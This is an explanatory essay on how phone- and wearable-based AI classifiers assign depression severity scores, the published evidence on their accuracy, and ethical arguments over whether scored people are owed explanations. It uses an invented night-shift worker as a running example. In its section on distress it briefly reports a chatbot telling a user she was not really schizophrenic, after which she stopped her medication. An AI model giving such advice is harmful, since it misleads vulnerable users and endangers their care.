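# Explaining AI severity scores in mental health to the people scored

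## Severity scores from behaviour, and the questions a scored person can ask

A severity classifier is a model that assigns a person a level of illness, such as mild or severe, from data about them. In mental health, the data often describe everyday behaviour, such as how long someone sleeps, how far they travel, how often they unlock their phone, and how they speak or write. Researchers have applied such models to depression more than to any other condition. Clinicians see their patients only occasionally, while a phone records all day, so developers hope to detect a decline between appointments. The scored person need not be a patient. Some scored people will eventually ask why they got their rating, and whether anyone can give them a true and useful answer depends on how the model produces the score.

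Ana, an invented person used as the running example, began working night shifts last month. An app on her phone registers short sleep at night and long days at home, and it rates her depression at 16, "moderately severe". When she fills in the standard depression questionnaire, her answers add up to 6.

### How behaviour becomes a score

The process starts with recording behaviour. A phone logs its location, when its owner unlocks the screen, which apps are in use, and which calls are made, taken and missed. A watch adds steps, heart rate and sleep. *Distinguishing Common Digital Phenotyping and Self-Report Parameters for Monitoring and Predicting Depression*, a review from March 2026, sorts this data into physical activity and location, behavioural patterns, physiology, sleep, and sociability. Speech and text are the other common sources. Schreynemackers, Leimhofer and colleagues (2026),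 in *Individual-Level Modeling of Depressive Symptom Severity Using Smartphone and Wearable Data*, asked patients to record 30 to 60 seconds of free speech each evening and analysed only its sound, such as loudness and the steadiness of the voice. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) used language models to rate interview transcripts.

Raw recordings are too long and messy to score directly, so researchers reduce them to features, numbers that each summarise a stretch of behaviour. In a small study, *Investigating Smartphone-Based Sensing Features for Depression Severity Prediction*, Terhorst, Messner and colleagues (2025) recruited volunteers from the general population, put an app on their Android phones, and matched each depression questionnaire to the 14 days of data it covered. They used GPS points to identify significant places, where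 the phone had stayed put for at least ten minutes. They then computed, among other things, the hours spent at the most visited place and location entropy, which is high when someone spreads their time over several places and low when they spend nearly all of it in one. They also computed similar measures for screen, apps and calls, and included the participants' own daily ratings of mood and sleep, for a total of 102 features.

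Every feature depends on assumptions about how people live. Adler, Stamatis and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring algorithmic bias to analyze the reliability of AI tools*, had no sleep sensor, so they estimated when people fell asleep and how long they slept from the times they unlocked their phones. Schreynemackers and colleagues split each day into night, from 6 p.m. to 6 a.m., and day, the other twelve hours. These choices are sensible for most people, but Ana is working at three in the morning and asleep at noon. A feature that counts her sleep between dusk and dawn can be accurate and still mostly reflect her shift.

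Next comes the mapping from features to a score. Researchers fit it to examples, that is, to people whose features and whose severity they both know. Terhorst and colleagues used linear regression, and their final model from phone sensors alone kept three features. With every quantity in standardised units (how many standard deviations it lies above or below the average), the model reads:

predicted severity = 0.39 × screen duration + 0.21 × variability of incoming-call length − 0.19 × variability of app entropy

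App entropy here measures how evenly a person spreads their use across apps. Questionnaire totals in this sample had a standard deviation of 4.44 points, so a participant whose screen duration was one standard deviation above average would get a prediction about 1.7 points higher (0.39 × 4.44), other things being equal.

Someone has to choose a threshold for a severity score, and a score that passes it leads to a flag, the decision to treat a person as high-risk or severely ill. Adler and colleagues describe the usual goal as near-continuous monitoring in which a raised score prompts some action, such as a follow-up by a care provider. Other designs address the user directly. *Use of Mobile Sensing Data for Longitudinal Monitoring and Prediction of Depression*, a systematic review by Amin, Schreynemackers and colleagues (2025), includes an app that showed people a small face whose expression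 stood for their predicted mood over the next three days. In *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data*, Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues (2026) at Google passed a sensor model's predictions, including a depression score, to a language model that drafted personal health summaries. With a design like that, the scored person may read advice influenced by a score without seeing the score.

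### What the model learns to match

The questionnaire behind most of these scores is the PHQ-9 (Patient Health Questionnaire). It asks how often the person has been troubled by nine symptoms in the last two weeks: little interest or pleasure, low mood, sleep problems, tiredness, changes in appetite, feeling bad about oneself, trouble concentrating, slowed or restless movement, and thoughts of self-harm. Each answer scores from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), so the total runs from 0 to 27. The PHQ-8 leaves out the self-harm item, so its total runs from 0 to 24. The usual screening threshold is 10 on both forms, as *LongCounsel-8* (2026) notes for the PHQ-8.

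| PHQ-9 total | Usual label | Ana |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | none or minimal | |
| 5–9 | mild | her own answers: 6 |
| 10–14 | moderate | |
| 15–19 | moderately severe | the app's rating: 16 |
| 20–27 | severe | |

Researchers move these cutoffs to suit their studies. *Explainable Prediction from Mobile Sensing Data through LLM-guided Concept Integration* (2026) labels everyone who scores above 4 "follow-up-needed", which would include Ana, based on her own answers. *HiMA-MDD* (2026), a system for clinical interviews, uses a speech model and sorts its output into 0–9, 10–14, and 15 or above, so a 6 is treated the same as a 0. Adler and colleagues doubt that any sharp cutoff is right, because answers to symptom scales fall on a continuum with no natural gap between people who are ill and people who are well.

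The questionnaire usually supplies the label, the value that the model learns to reproduce. *Smartphone-Based Digital Phenotyping Across Health Conditions* (Dumas, Hokayem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 65 studies that used phone sensors alone. Of these, 41 took their reference values from established scales such as the PHQ-9, another 18 took them from repeated self-ratings during the day, and only 9 used diagnoses that a clinician had confirmed. So a typical severity classifier has learned how people with a given pattern of behaviour tend to answer a questionnaire, without access to illness itself.

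Self-report is a decent guide to what an interviewer would find. In *The Digital Mental Health Study assessed feasibility of large-scale digital sensing*, a year-long study of phone and watch users, Douglas, Congdon and colleagues (2026) compared the self-report PHQ-9 with an interview-based depression scale on the same day. The totals had a rank correlation of 0.81, but matching items on the two scales agreed less well, at 0.42 to 0.69. *Do Depressive Facial Patterns Transfer Across Cultures and Contexts?* (2026) notes that clinician-administered scales give more reliable estimates of severity, especially compared with forms that people fill in unsupervised.

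If the app's developers trained it on questionnaires, its score of 16 is an estimate of how Ana would answer the form, which she has already answered. Her behaviour might still reveal distress that she understated, because a model can pick up a resemblance between Ana and people who behaved as she does and answered frankly. But the training data didn't identify any cases where the form was wrong and the phone was right, so the developers can't tell from those data how often that happens. A score from a model trained on clinicians' ratings would be stronger evidence against her answers. The form can also mislead, because two of its items concern sleep and tiredness and can together yield six points. Someone who has just started working nights could therefore reach Ana's total without any low mood.

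### Severity now and risk later

A severity score describes the present, or at most the past two weeks, and can go out of date quickly. Douglas and colleagues had more than four thousand people repeat the PHQ-8 every two weeks for up to a year. Among those who started at 10 or above, 89% at some point dropped at least five points to a score below 10. Among those who started below 10, 39% at some point rose at least five points to a score above 10.

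A risk score estimates the chance that a person will have a new depressive episode, enter hospital or attempt suicide. It can differ from a severity score, because someone who is severely depressed today may never attempt suicide, while someone with a low severity score may. Predicting depression also seems to be harder than detecting it. *The Performance of Wearable Device–Based Artificial Intelligence in Detecting Depression* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies of watches and wristbands. For detecting present depression, sensitivity (the share of depressed people whom the models correctly identified) was 0.89, and specificity (the share of people without depression whom the models correctly identified) was 0.93. For predicting depressive episodes, based on only three datasets, sensitivity was 0.86 and specificity was 0.65, which means the models gave a false alarm in about a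 third of the cases where no episode occurred.

*Longitudinal wearable monitoring and polygenic risk for incident major depressive disorder* (2026) tests how well models predict who will develop depression for the first time on record. It measures this by the C-index, which is roughly the chance that, of two people, the model assigns the higher risk to the one who falls ill sooner. Background facts such as age, sex, education and smoking gave a C-index of 0.637. A genetic score raised that to 0.650, wearable data from the start of the study to 0.679, and monthly updates from the wearable to 0.703. Data on movement and sleep added more than the genetic score did, though overall performance remained modest.

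Much of the evidence on predicting suicide comes from models that read health records, including diagnoses, prescriptions, admissions and earlier attempts. Hardly any comes from sensed behaviour. *Passive Sensing for Mental Health Monitoring Using Machine Learning* (Shen, Qi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 42 sensing studies and found one on suicidal ideation. A classifier trained on the PHQ-8 has no label for suicidal ideation, because the questionnaire omits that item. So results from health records don't show that an app like Ana's can detect suicide risk, and her score of 16 does not specifically measure it, though a worried reader might think it does. The difference in data also affects how well a person can understand and check an explanation, since they can confirm a hospital admission in their record and will know what it meant, but few people know their location entropy.

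### How well phones and watches track depression

The published accuracies are high, but the samples behind them are often small. Besides the pooled figures from Liu and colleagues, four of the nine long-running studies that Amin and colleagues reviewed reported accuracies between 81% and 91%. However, Liu and colleagues report that 11 of their 16 studies used one public dataset, which contains recordings of 55 people. None of the studies in Amin and colleagues' review checked whether predictions stayed reliable over time. The median study had 52 participants in the review by Dumas and colleagues and about 60 in the one by Shen and colleagues. Shen and colleagues also found that 19 of their 42 studies recorded for a week or less and that only one had tested its model on outside data.

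Accuracy tends to fall as samples grow. Adler and colleagues trained models on 650 people across the United States to recognise a PHQ-8 score of 10 or more, and their best model reached an AUC of 0.55. The AUC is the chance that a model scores a random case above a random non-case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Earlier work had found that depressed people move less and leave home less, which fits the symptoms of fatigue and lost interest. But *Depression predictions from GPS-based mobility do not generalize well* had already found, according to the summary in *OAK-Mind* (2026), that predictions from GPS did substantially worse in a large and varied sample than in a smaller sample of students. Models also often transfer poorly between datasets. *PULSE* (2026) cites GLOBEM, a benchmark of 18 algorithms on four long-term datasets, in which many of the results across datasets were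 near chance.

Terhorst and colleagues report that, among 107 participants, three phone features explained about 20% of the variance in severity (confidence interval 8% to 36%). Severity totals had a standard deviation of 4.44 points, so guessing the average for everybody would give a typical error of about 4.4 points. Using the phone features reduces that only to about 4.0. People's answers when asked several times a day how they felt explained 35% of the variance, and the two sources together explained 45%.

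Narayanswamy and colleagues first trained their model, SensorFM, on more than a trillion minutes of unlabelled data from five million wearers, and then fitted it to health outcomes in separate groups. Its predictions correlated with PHQ-8 scores at 0.45, up from 0.32 for their smallest version, but that still explains only about a fifth of the variance, as in the study of 107 volunteers. The newer result is more reliable because it comes from people whom the researchers had held out when fitting the prediction. The AUC was 0.73 for mild depression and 0.91 for whether a person was currently in work. This difference does not prove that the depression score depends on employment, but it does show that the data reflect working life much more clearly than mood, and Ana's working life has just changed.

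A related problem appears in one of the better recent results, *Using wearable data to detect depression severity across clinical and non-clinical samples* (Hehlmann, Tutunji and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave Garmin watches to 282 people and predicted who scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9 with an AUC of 0.82. The participants were outpatients in Trier, with an average score of 15, and students in the Netherlands, with an average of 7. A model given only each person's group, with no watch data, reached 0.78. When the researchers controlled for age, the AUC dropped to 0.71. The most influential predictors also changed, from variability in sleep duration, the lowest waking heart rate and the highest daily step count to variability in bedtime, the usual time of waking and variability in resting heart rate. A participant who asked which behaviour had led to their score would therefore have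 received a different answer depending on whether the analyst controlled for age.

Perhaps models should compare people only with themselves. Schreynemackers and colleagues tried this with 11 patients who had recurrent depression and rated two core symptoms every evening for up to a year. They tested their models against a benchmark that predicted each person would be as depressed as their average so far. Linear models beat the benchmark in 8 patients, and nonlinear models beat it in a different set of 8. The improvements ranged from 0.05 to 1.23 points on a 20-point scale, and the kinds of behaviour that helped varied from patient to patient. Adler and colleagues found that personalising their models raised the AUC from 0.55 to 0.68, but using each person's first questionnaire answer as the prediction scored above 0.80.

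Ratings from text do somewhat better than the large phone study, with the language models in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* reaching a median AUC of about 0.75. Douglas and colleagues have collected up to twelve months of iPhone and Apple Watch data, which may settle some of this, but so far they have published on recruitment, adherence and symptoms, not on prediction. For now, sensor data give some information about groups but not much about any one person, so a phone-based score of 16 is a poor reason to set aside a person's own score of 6.

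### Opaque models and explanations that merely sound right

The three-feature formula above is an interpretable model, meaning it is simple enough that its own working can serve as the explanation. Anyone who has a participant's three values can redo the sum and see what each contributed. A model is opaque if a person cannot follow how it gets from input to output, even with full access to it. Opacity is different from secrecy, although people often confuse the two. A company can keep an interpretable formula secret or publish every parameter of an opaque model.

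The largest version of SensorFM has about a hundred million parameters, which it learned by filling in missing stretches of sensor data. It turns a person's recordings into a long list of numbers, which the researchers compress to 50 components before fitting a linear formula. Terhorst and colleagues also used a linear formula, but theirs weighted screen duration. The SensorFM formula weights components that don't correspond to any named behaviour, so its scores are hard to explain. Adler and colleagues' best model is opaque because it averages a hundred decision trees. A patient reader could trace any one of them, but nobody can hold them all in mind at once.

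People can't read an opaque model's reasons directly from its workings, so they need a separate explanation, which can be plausible without being faithful. A faithful explanation correctly reports what made the model give its output. A plausible explanation sounds right to its reader, whether or not it is faithful. Suppose the app tells Ana, "Your score is high because you are sleeping badly and withdrawing from people." This sounds right because poor sleep and withdrawal are familiar signs of depression. The app actually used short sleep at night and long days at home. "Badly" and "withdrawing" are interpretations, and in her case they are wrong. If the score had come mainly from screen use at three in the morning, the explanation would be entirely false but sound just as plausible.

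An explanation can also be faithful to the model but seem implausible. "The length of your incoming calls varied more than other people's" would be a faithful part of an explanation of a score from Terhorst and colleagues' model, but most people would find it baffling. Readers judge plausibility by what they already believe about depression, so they cannot tell when an explanation misdescribes the model. Technical methods do not guarantee faithfulness either. Schreynemackers and colleagues warn that widely used ways of dividing a score among features can mislead when the features depend on one another, as sleep, time at home and phone use do.

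### Four questions

When Ana asks "why?", she could mean any of four things:

- What in my data produced this score?
- Does it show that I am this ill?
- What would have changed it?
- Why are you doing this because of it?

Ana's case shows how a good answer to one question can leave the others open. Her score came from short night sleep and long days at home. Even if that account is complete and faithful, it does not show that she is moderately severely depressed, because the same behaviour means different things in different lives. Adler and colleagues found that more phone use in the morning went with lower risk of depression among people aged 18 to 25 but higher risk among those aged 65 to 74. Regular daily movement went with lower risk among the employed and higher risk among people on disability. *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry*, a 2026 review, describes such signals as "not inherently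 psychiatric". The faithful account is still useful because Ana knows about the night shifts and can use it to spot the mistake.

Evidence of illness doesn't explain a score either. If Ana's own answers had also come to 16, the app would have been right about her, but it could have been right by accident, with a score based entirely on her shift pattern.

Ana might ask what would have changed her score. Sleeping at night and going out by day presumably would have, but so would lending her phone to a friend with an office job, which would do nothing for her health. Such an answer describes the model's inputs, though people will be tempted to take it as advice on how to get better. Terhorst and colleagues caution against that step because more screen time might result from depression, contribute to it, or share a cause with it, and their design cannot distinguish these possibilities. Ana also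 cannot work out the answer from a list of what raised her score. If the short nights had added four points, her score without them would be 12, still over a threshold of 10, so removing even the biggest contributor might not remove the flag. In a nonlinear model, subtracting the four points may not give the right score, because the effect of one feature can depend on the values of the others.

The question of what people do with the score is different because the answer depends on someone's decision. Someone chose to act at 10, or at 15, and chose whether acting means a notification, a phone call or a note to a doctor. Good reasons for those choices would take account of the burden on the person who receives the action, the harm of missing a case, and the share of flagged people who turn out to be ill (the positive predictive value). They would also take account of people other than Ana.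 Adler and colleagues point out that overestimating risk in healthy people on low incomes draws care away from others who need it, while underestimating it in men may make them even less likely to seek help. An organisation could explain every score faithfully and still have no good reason for how it acts on them. It could also have sound reasons for a policy built on an opaque model, such as sending everyone above 15 a friendly message that they are free to ignore.

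So Ana would have to put her questions to different people. A developer with full access to the model might be able to tell her what produced the score and what would have changed it. Judging whether the score shows that she is ill requires evidence about Ana and about people who live as she does, and the developer may have neither. Whoever set the threshold has to give the reasons for acting on the score.

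## Whether a scored person is owed an explanation

Whether anyone has a duty to answer Ana's questions is a moral matter, separate from what the law requires and what patients say they want. Philosophers and clinicians have argued for such a duty in several ways, and their arguments support different duties.

### Contesting a wrong score

The most familiar argument starts from the possibility of error. It has three premises:

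- A wrong score can harm the scored person.
- People can contest a score only if they know its grounds.
- The scored person knows relevant facts that the model lacks.

If all of these are true, anyone who acts on a score but hides the reasons for it exposes the scored person to a harm which that person could have helped prevent.

The clearest example of harm comes from outside depression. Pozzi (2023), in *Testimonial injustice in medical machine learning*, describes how an American hospital discharged a woman named Kathryn in July 2020 while she was still seriously unwell. NarxCare, a system that estimates a patient's risk of misusing opioids, had given her a high score, and pharmacies turned her away as well. She knew she had never misused drugs, but saying so made no difference.

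Most depression scores don't have such serious consequences. If the app only suggests that Ana go for a walk, a mistake irritates her for a moment, and a duty to explain every such message would be excessive. So the duty has to depend on what people do with the score. But a score that prompts a friendly message today could end up in a file that an insurer reads next year.

The premise that people can contest a score only if they know its grounds should be weakened to say that they can contest it much more effectively when they know them. Ana can dispute the app's 16 by giving her own 6, without any idea of how the app reached its figure. Philosophers distinguish between rebutting a claim, which means giving evidence that it is false, and undercutting it, which means showing that the evidence offered for it doesn't support it. Ana's 6 is a rebuttal. It leaves her doctor with two conflicting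 numbers, and the doctor may suspect that she played down her symptoms. If Ana learns that the score came from short sleep at night and long days at home, she can undercut it by explaining that she works nights, which leaves little reason to believe the 16.

With risk scores, the weaker premise is close to the original one. Ana can report how she has felt for the past two weeks, but nobody can report from experience whether they will be in hospital by spring. Kathryn truthfully said that she had never misused opioids, but this didn't contradict a prediction that she might. So someone contesting a prediction mostly has to challenge its grounds.

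These grounds don't always have to be personal. Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* discusses an algorithm that the Australian government used to find people who had been overpaid welfare. It spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year, so people with seasonal or irregular work seemed to have earned money in fortnights when they had earned little or none. Many received notices of debts they did not owe. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct the mistakes without a detailed account of their own case. Similarly, if Ana's app counts only sleep between dusk and dawn, a public statement saying so would tell her most of what she needs.

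Scored people can supply some relevant facts that the model lacks, even though depression can distort how people judge their own state and some people hide it. Ana's shift rota, for example, is easy to check whatever her mood. A more serious limit is that she has to recognise the grounds for her score as part of her life. Her job obviously bears on "you sleep little at night", but nothing she knows obviously bears on one of the 50 unnamed components in SensorFM's formula. This argument for explaining scores therefore calls for grounds stated as recognisable behaviour, and the developer of an opaque model may have no faithful way to state them that way.

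### Explanation as a means of self-advocacy

Vredenburgh's own, broader argument starts from an interest in "informed self-advocacy", which is the ability to have one's interests heard when others make the rules, to adjust one's behaviour to those rules, and to hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. Vredenburgh adopts an account on which rights limit what decision-makers may do. On this account, a right is justified only if it protects an important and widespread interest that is under threat, does so better than the alternatives, and imposes burdens that nobody could reasonably reject.

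Vredenburgh argues that the interest in an explanation is weighty enough for one to be owed, but limits this argument to institutions that are hierarchical and that people cannot realistically avoid. Ana chose to install the app and can delete it, so on this argument its maker may owe her very little. She would have a much stronger claim if her employer required the app, or if a health service used its score to decide who gets treatment.

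Vredenburgh argues that most people need an explanation, against the sceptical view that evidence of something having gone wrong is enough. Her example is Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and was turned down for all of them. The applications included personality tests, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. He had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder about eighteen months earlier. No employer explained anything to him, but this one piece of evidence was enough for his father, a retired lawyer, to file a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh argues that most people in Behm's position would not have seen that they had grounds for complaint, because a non-expert can rarely tell whether a feature is a sensible thing to measure.

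Vredenburgh asks for a normative explanation, meaning the rule and the main reasons for thinking it appropriate. Someone would have to tell Ana not only that the app counts sleep at night, but also why short sleep at night is a reason to think that a person is depressed. She could then see that the reason doesn't apply to her.

The argument that people need explanations so they can adjust their behaviour to the rules applies less well to mental health. A loan applicant who learns the criteria can pay off debts and become a better borrower. Ana could learn what lowers her score and do it without feeling any better. Vredenburgh anticipates this gaming, and therefore wants people to learn what generally causes the outcome that matters, in this case recovery, instead of what changes the score. Correlational studies like the one by Terhorst and colleagues cannot show what causes recovery. The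 arguments from accountability and from having a say in the rules apply much better to severity scores. Shift workers, for example, could have told the developers before anyone was scored that not everyone sleeps at night.

An explanation helps people advocate for themselves only if it is true and they can understand it. A simple account of a complex model may be false, while a true one may be too complicated to use, and tailoring an account to each person is expensive. Vredenburgh proposes requiring only a high-level description of the rules and giving people free access to experts who can help them use it. When Indiana piloted automated decisions about who could receive welfare, a state senator complained that people who received a notice saying "failure to cooperate" no longer had a caseworker they could ring to find out which document or signature was missing.

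Some models are so complex that even a high-level description will be somewhat inaccurate. For these models, Vredenburgh's answer depends on what is at stake. When little is at stake, the right to an explanation doesn't apply. When a decision hands out important benefits, a rough explanation may do. When it imposes serious harms or settles what people are entitled to, decision-makers may not use an opaque procedure that leaves people unable to understand how to comply with the rules. A clinic might use Ana's score of 16 to offer her extra therapy sessions, or a hospital might use it to help justify keeping her there against her will. The same model's opacity would be much harder to justify in the second case.

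*No right to an explanation* opposes *The Right to Explanation*, arguing that people have no such right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. Even if that is correct, a doctor may still owe Ana an explanation as part of good care, but she would have no general claim to one from every organisation that scores her.

### What a severity label does to the person who reads it

The arguments so far mostly concern mistakes, but another applies even when the score is right. Its premises are that a label such as "moderately severe" can change how people see themselves, that people in distress are especially likely to accept it without question, and that an explanation would help them keep it in proportion.

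*The Agony of Opacity* (Pendse, Gergle and colleagues, 2025) gives the best support for the claim about distress. It reviews research which found that people in distress tend to read neutral information as negative or about themselves, find it harder to reflect on new information, and jump to conclusions more easily. Acute distress may also make people more likely to accept a statement as fact and act on it, particularly when it seems to come from an authority. One person who used a chatbot for support told interviewers that "it's pure science". Another stopped taking her medication after a chatbot told her that she wasn't really schizophrenic.

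This evidence is about chatbots and the psychology of distress, so applying it to severity scores is an inference. The inference is reasonable because a number with a clinical label looks at least as authoritative as a chatbot's reply. Ana, who is tired from her new shifts, might start to take her tiredness as a symptom if the app shows her only the result "moderately severe depression". Someone who really is severely depressed is at greater risk, because the illness itself makes it harder to treat the score as an estimate.

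It is less clear that an explanation would help. Pendse and colleagues warn that additional information can make an output seem more valid and make the reader less vigilant. They also warn that showing users a chatbot's intermediate reasoning could overwhelm them or leave them feeling pathologised, as if they were only a set of symptoms. For such reasons they avoid the word "explanation", which they think casts the person as a passive recipient of knowledge from an authority. They propose "reflective interpretability", which means that users should be able to make sense of how an output arose, know the system's limits, and get help working out what the output means in their own lives. This is different from having an interpretable model. They also want a channel for complaints, with staff who investigate and report back.

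So the argument does support a duty to tell people how much weight their score deserves. Listing the behaviours behind the score would not fulfil that duty. "Your score is 16 because you slept badly and stayed at home" may worry Ana more than the bare number. "This is a rough estimate from your phone, it is often wrong, and you know things about your life that it doesn't take into account" would probably worry her less, even though it doesn't explain what produced the score.

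### When a score counts for more than a person's word

Pozzi argues that Kathryn suffered testimonial injustice in addition to losing her treatment. The philosopher Miranda Fricker uses this term for cases in which people receive less credibility than they deserve because of prejudice about their social identity. A common example is a doctor who takes a woman's report of pain less seriously because she is a woman. According to Pozzi, clinicians treat opioid scores as signs of whether to believe the patient. The scores shouldn't be used this way, and patients who lose credibility for a bad reason are wronged as people who know things about themselves.

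There is some evidence that clinicians use scores in this way. In a study Pozzi cites, they reported declining to prescribe to new patients with worrying profiles, except for acute conditions they could verify. A depression score can also easily turn into a judgement about honesty, even if, unlike an opioid score, it isn't partly about whether a patient might be lying. When the app gives 16 and Ana's answers give 6, a doctor who trusts the app has to conclude that she is hiding her symptoms or doesn't recognise them.

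Pozzi argues that the scores don't deserve this role mainly because they rest on correlations across a population, which no one may apply to an individual without considering that person's situation. Pozzi accepts that a doctor with valid reasons may disregard what a patient says, and does not go so far as to reject all reasoning from groups to individuals, which most of medicine relies on. The issue is therefore how good a reason the score provides. A highly accurate score could be a good reason to question someone's account, but phone-based depression scores are much too inaccurate for that, as the accuracy figures for large samples showed.

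A model that misjudges night workers can also do them an injustice, even though nobody is prejudiced against them. Pozzi argues that a model can build existing inequality into its inputs. Criminal history, for instance, reflects how heavily the police patrol a neighbourhood as well as what its residents do. Depression models have a similar weakness, as the contrast between employed people and people on disability showed. The errors then fall on particular groups, even if nobody intended it. Scale makes this worse, because a colleague may notice and correct one doctor's bias, but a flawed score follows the patient from doctor to doctor. BMJ's *How much credibility does my testimony deserve* (2023), Pozzi's brief restatement of the argument, also points to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over other evidence without good reason.

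An explanation alone would not put this right. Kathryn's doctor could have listed every factor behind her score and still not believed her, and a detailed list might even have made the score more convincing. On this argument, someone with the power to change the decision must first listen to the patient and give her account the weight it deserves. Knowing the grounds for the score then helps both of them judge whether it is a good enough reason to doubt her.

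### Medicine without mechanisms

The opposing case starts from drugs that are widely used even though nobody fully understands how they work. Doctors have prescribed lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century without being sure how it works. Scientific American reports that nobody is certain how acetaminophen (paracetamol) relieves pain and fever, although an estimated 52 million Americans use a product containing it every week. Patients accept these drugs because trials and long experience have shown what they do. Opponents argue that if such evidence is enough for a drug people swallow, it should also be enough for a score.

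Convincing explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they had a plausible theory that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Trials eventually showed that the theory was wrong, after many women had undergone a more drastic operation than they needed. Human judgement is often opaque too. A psychiatrist may sense that a patient is getting worse without being able to say which signs led to that impression. Insisting that models be explainable, even when that makes them less accurate, could leave more ill people without help.

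Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, add that current explanation methods are unlikely to deliver trust, transparency or less bias in decisions about individual patients. They want developers instead to test systems thoroughly in many different populations, and to show that patients do better and that marginalised groups don't bear more of the harm. If they are right about the methods, a duty to explain could give Ana a plausible explanation that misrepresents how the system reached her score, which would be worse than being told "we don't know".

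Ghassemi and colleagues make a strong argument against requiring an explanation for every medical model. It does little to support phone-based severity scores, though, because it relies entirely on validation, and these scores are weakly validated. By the same standard, most of them aren't ready for decisions about individuals, with or without an explanation.

Unlike a drug, a score of 16 describes Ana, and the description can be true or false. This difference alone does little to settle whether she is owed an explanation, because a blood test result also describes a person, and few patients could explain how the laboratory measured their potassium. But patients can't feel their potassium level, whereas Ana can feel whether she has lost interest in things, and her reports of such symptoms are a large part of what "depressed" means on the questionnaire the model learned to match. When a score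 concerns present symptoms, the scored person is an independent source of evidence, and it would be strange to leave her out.

Validation also measures accuracy across a group, so it can show that a model is right about 80% of people without showing whether Ana is among the other 20%. Knowing the grounds for her score can show her that she is an exception. Better validation could sometimes reveal this too. If the developers had tested the app on night workers and found that it failed, they could tell her not to rely on it. But Ana will notice what is unusual about her own life even when the developers haven't thought to test for it.

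Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, accepts that validation can sometimes justify a clinician in relying on an opaque model, but thinks more is needed when doctor and patient are supposed to decide together. In Holm's example, a model ranks treatments for a woman with breast cancer and recommends removing both breasts. Her doctor can tell her that the model is very accurate, but not why it ranks this treatment above the others, so they have little to discuss. A supporter of validation could reply that outcome figures for each treatment would give them plenty to discuss. That reply works fairly well for a choice between treatments, but less well for Ana, who first has to decide whether she has the problem that the treatment is for.

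### Whether it is enough to explain the score to a clinician

Perhaps the developer should explain the score to a doctor and leave the rest to the doctor. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* takes roughly this view. It recommends explanations that let doctors reconstruct which factors were crucial to an output, to help them evaluate it. Doctors have the training to do this, and they usually make the decision.

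Some evidence suggests that explanations help. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) defends explanations that only approximate what an opaque model does. It cites a study in which radiologists working with a model were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when the software highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had most influenced the model. The highlighting made the radiologists more likely to follow the model when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. The paper also points out that human experts often give reasons that don't match how they reached a judgement, and that people rely on those reasons anyway.

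A radiologist can look at the highlighted patch of lung, but a doctor who learns that long days at home raised Ana's score has to ask her about them. An explanation of a behaviour-based score therefore helps most when the clinician passes it on to the person scored. Often there is no clinician, as when an app sends its message straight to the user. Blackman and Veerapen (2025) review the debate and find the case against opaque models compelling for systems that act autonomously, though not for medical AI in general. An app that interprets Ana's behaviour and advises her directly is close to that kind of system.

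Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, suggest adding "institutional explanations". As Hatherley and colleagues describe them, these cover how the developers designed the system, what they did to avoid bias, how they worked with the people who would use it, and why anyone should trust them. An organisation can provide these explanations even when nobody can trace how the system produced an individual score.

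### Who would have to answer which question

| Argument | What Ana would need to know | Who would have to tell her |
|---|---|---|
| Contesting errors | What in my data produced this score? | whoever acts on the score, with the developer's help |
| Self-advocacy | What general rules produced it, and why are you doing this because of it? | the institution, and a free adviser |
| Effect of the label | Does it show that I am this ill? | whoever gives her the score |
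| Weight of her own word | Does it show that I am this ill, given what I have told you? | the clinician who compares the two |
| Validation | How often is it right about people like me? | the developer, on the basis of thorough testing |
| Explaining to the clinician | What in my data produced this score? | the developer tells the clinician, who discusses it with her |

The table omits the question of what would have changed the score because it is relevant to only one part of the self-advocacy argument, the part about adjusting one's behaviour, which fits depression badly. The question of what in Ana's data produced the score matters most for contesting errors, but the developer of an opaque model may be unable to answer it faithfully. That would not remove the duty to give Ana a fair chance to object. Anyone who can't tell her what the score is based on has less reason to act on it against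 her word, but can still use it as a reason to ask her how she is.

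## Explaining which behaviours moved the score

To explain what in a person's data produced a score, developers usually use attribution, which calculates how much each input raised or lowered the score. The two most common methods are SHAP and LIME. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports interviews with 15 practitioners, of whom eight named SHAP, seven named LIME, and one used such methods in depression detection. Both methods run the model on many altered versions of a person's data and record how the output changes. Neither requires access to the model's inner workings, so developers can use them on opaque models.

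### Dividing the points

Suppose Ana's app uses this invented formula:

score = 10 + 2S + 2H + 2SH

S is 1 for someone who sleeps little at night and 0 for anyone else. H is 1 for someone who spends their days at home and 0 for anyone else. Ana does both, so she scores 10 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 16, while a person who does neither scores 10. An attribution has to divide the six-point difference between the two behaviours. Each behaviour adds two points by itself, but the last two points are added only when both are present, and the formula doesn't determine how to divide them between the behaviours.

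The mathematician Lloyd Shapley solved this problem in 1953 for players who earn a payoff together. His method adds the players one at a time, records how much each one changes the payoff, and averages each player's changes over every possible order. If short sleep is added first, the score rises from 10 to 12, and adding days at home then raises it to 16. In the other order, days at home add two points and short sleep adds four. Each behaviour is therefore credited with three points, the average of two and four.

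For any number of features, the Shapley value of feature i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) ]

Here n is the number of features, and the sum is over every set T of features that excludes i. The term v(T) is the score when only the features in T are known, so the second bracket is how much the score changes when feature i is also known. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders of the features in which those in T, and no others, come before i. With two features, both weights are one half, and short sleep contributes ½ × (12 − 10) + ½ × (16 − 12) = 3.

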